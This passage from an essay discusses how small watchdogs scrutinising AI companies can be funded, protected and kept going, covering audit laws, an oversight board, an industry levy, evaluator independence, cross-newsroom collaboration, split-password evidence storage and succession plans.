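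Coordination can also go too far. Twenty-two organizations that help journalists in distress share information, partly to avoid duplicating each other's work (Media Defence's *Emergency defence*). This saves money, but when the six help desks closed, their clients could still get help only because another organization did the same work. Funders should pay for some overlap. Media Defence has moved in this direction by supporting local legal groups, which asked above all for long-term, continuous funding (Media Defence's *Partner Impact Report 2025*). In France it helped create the Ripostes Fund, which launched in October 2025 and has paid the legal costs of two independent outlets (Media Defence).

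### Would public audits help small critics?

Governments could support outside scrutiny more reliably than donors by requiring it. Illinois was the first US state to do so. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

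Both measures mainly create work for auditors. A firm that audits a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs a large staff, expensive insurance and a client willing to pay. METR refuses payment from AI companies, so it would have to change its rules to take such a job, and The Midas Project would have no use for one. A watchdog could use the auditor's report, though. If the report listed each safety promise and whether the company had kept it, a three-person watchdog could check the company's public statements against it without asking an employee to take a risk. If the company published only a certificate, the watchdog would gain very little and might find it harder to get attention, because the company could say that professionals had already looked.

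Some reformers want a body to oversee AI companies' auditors. The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Those companies fund it through a compulsory fee based mostly on their size, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. About 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 had serious deficiencies, although inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits. An AI equivalent would probably improve the paid auditors' work, but it would help small critics only if it also accepted their complaints and had to answer them.

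A levy on AI companies could fund their critics directly. For example, a 0.01% levy on $50 billion of AI revenue would raise $5 million a year, about 60% of what METR spent in 2024. A tenth of the levy would cover the thirty-member defense fund's costs for about two and a half ordinary years. The companies would object that they were paying people to attack them, and the objection would be fair if nobody checked the quality of the work. A greater danger is that officials would choose the recipients. An administration whose adviser describes AI safety groups as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is unlikely to fund them fairly, and the next administration might favor its allies.

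The European Union pays for a similar service. Its ProtectDefenders.eu program supported more than 10,460 human rights defenders in a recent reporting period, with help including legal aid, digital protection and temporary relocation, though EEAS's *ProtectDefenders.eu Annual Report 2024–2025* reports that demand far exceeds funding. Nongovernmental organizations run the program, which puts some distance between politicians and individual grants. A levy could do the same if the law fixed its rate and an independent panel awarded multiyear grants.

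*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows that money alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. It examines who designed the tests in 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa, and who controlled the computers, funding and access to models. All 12 ran on time-limited resources, and one benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of computing. Where African researchers designed the tests but depended on others to run them, they were at most partly independent. The two projects that scored high for independence controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. One of these, SAfriSenti, had no outside funding and used university hardware and rented cloud computers, so control need not be expensive, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size.

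The sample is small, and the researchers say the link between control and independence is partly built into their definitions. Their findings on joint tests by government AI institutes are more informative. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while neither Kenya nor Canada, a rich country, has a documented role in running them. Control could become concentrated in the same way at any shared testing center funded by a levy. A small evaluator should have the right to choose its own questions, run the tests itself and test again when the company releases a new model.

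Legal protections such as a safe harbor for testing and a federal anti-SLAPP law would help small critics more than an audit requirement would, and at lower cost. They would reduce the need for a legal defense fund, which an audit requirement would not do.

### Keeping the work alive without the group

An attack on a watchdog achieves less if other people can finish its work. In 2015 an anonymous source gave the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The leak grew to 11.5 million documents. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which brought in more than 100 news organizations. The partners searched the files through a secure shared system, checked stories in their own countries, and published their reporting together in April 2016 as the Panama Papers. Because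 many newsrooms had the files, suing or threatening one newspaper could not have kept the story quiet.

Collaboration can also keep an investigation going after a journalist is killed. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Forbidden Stories, a French nonprofit that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists, brought together 45 reporters from 18 news organizations to pursue her investigations.

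A watchdog can publish an important report with one newspaper and one other nonprofit. Each partner should check the central claims for itself, because a company could sue all three if they publish the same error. Working with partners also increases the number of people who could leak the findings early or expose a source. Partners usually need the evidence but not the source's name.

The evidence should exist in more than one place. A group can give an encrypted drive to a partner and split the password so that no one person can open the drive. Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, does this with simple geometry. If the secret is 42, the group picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 42 + 7x. The director gets the point (1, 49), the group's lawyer gets (2, 56) and a trusted partner gets (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line through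 their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42. One point isn't enough to find the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real software uses very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

The three people holding shares of the password should practice recovering a harmless file, because losing two shares means losing the evidence. Splitting the password protects against theft and accidents but not against a court order, because evidence that a group can get back on request generally still counts as within its control. A partner that holds a copy can receive its own subpoena, and it should agree beforehand to tell the group at once if it does.

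The group also needs a succession plan of about a page. Two people should be able to sign checks, reach the lawyer and get into the website. The plan should name who takes over an unfinished report if the director falls ill, resigns or has to leave the country. Each source should decide in advance whether a successor may contact them, since they agreed to trust one person, not the whole group.

If the group closes, it must preserve any files under a litigation hold, which a lawyer can keep. It should give other source material to a partner only if the source consents, and otherwise destroy it on schedule. Someone should also keep paying for the web address, which costs perhaps $20 a year. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the address, recreate the old email accounts and receive messages from AI company employees who don't know the watchdog has closed.
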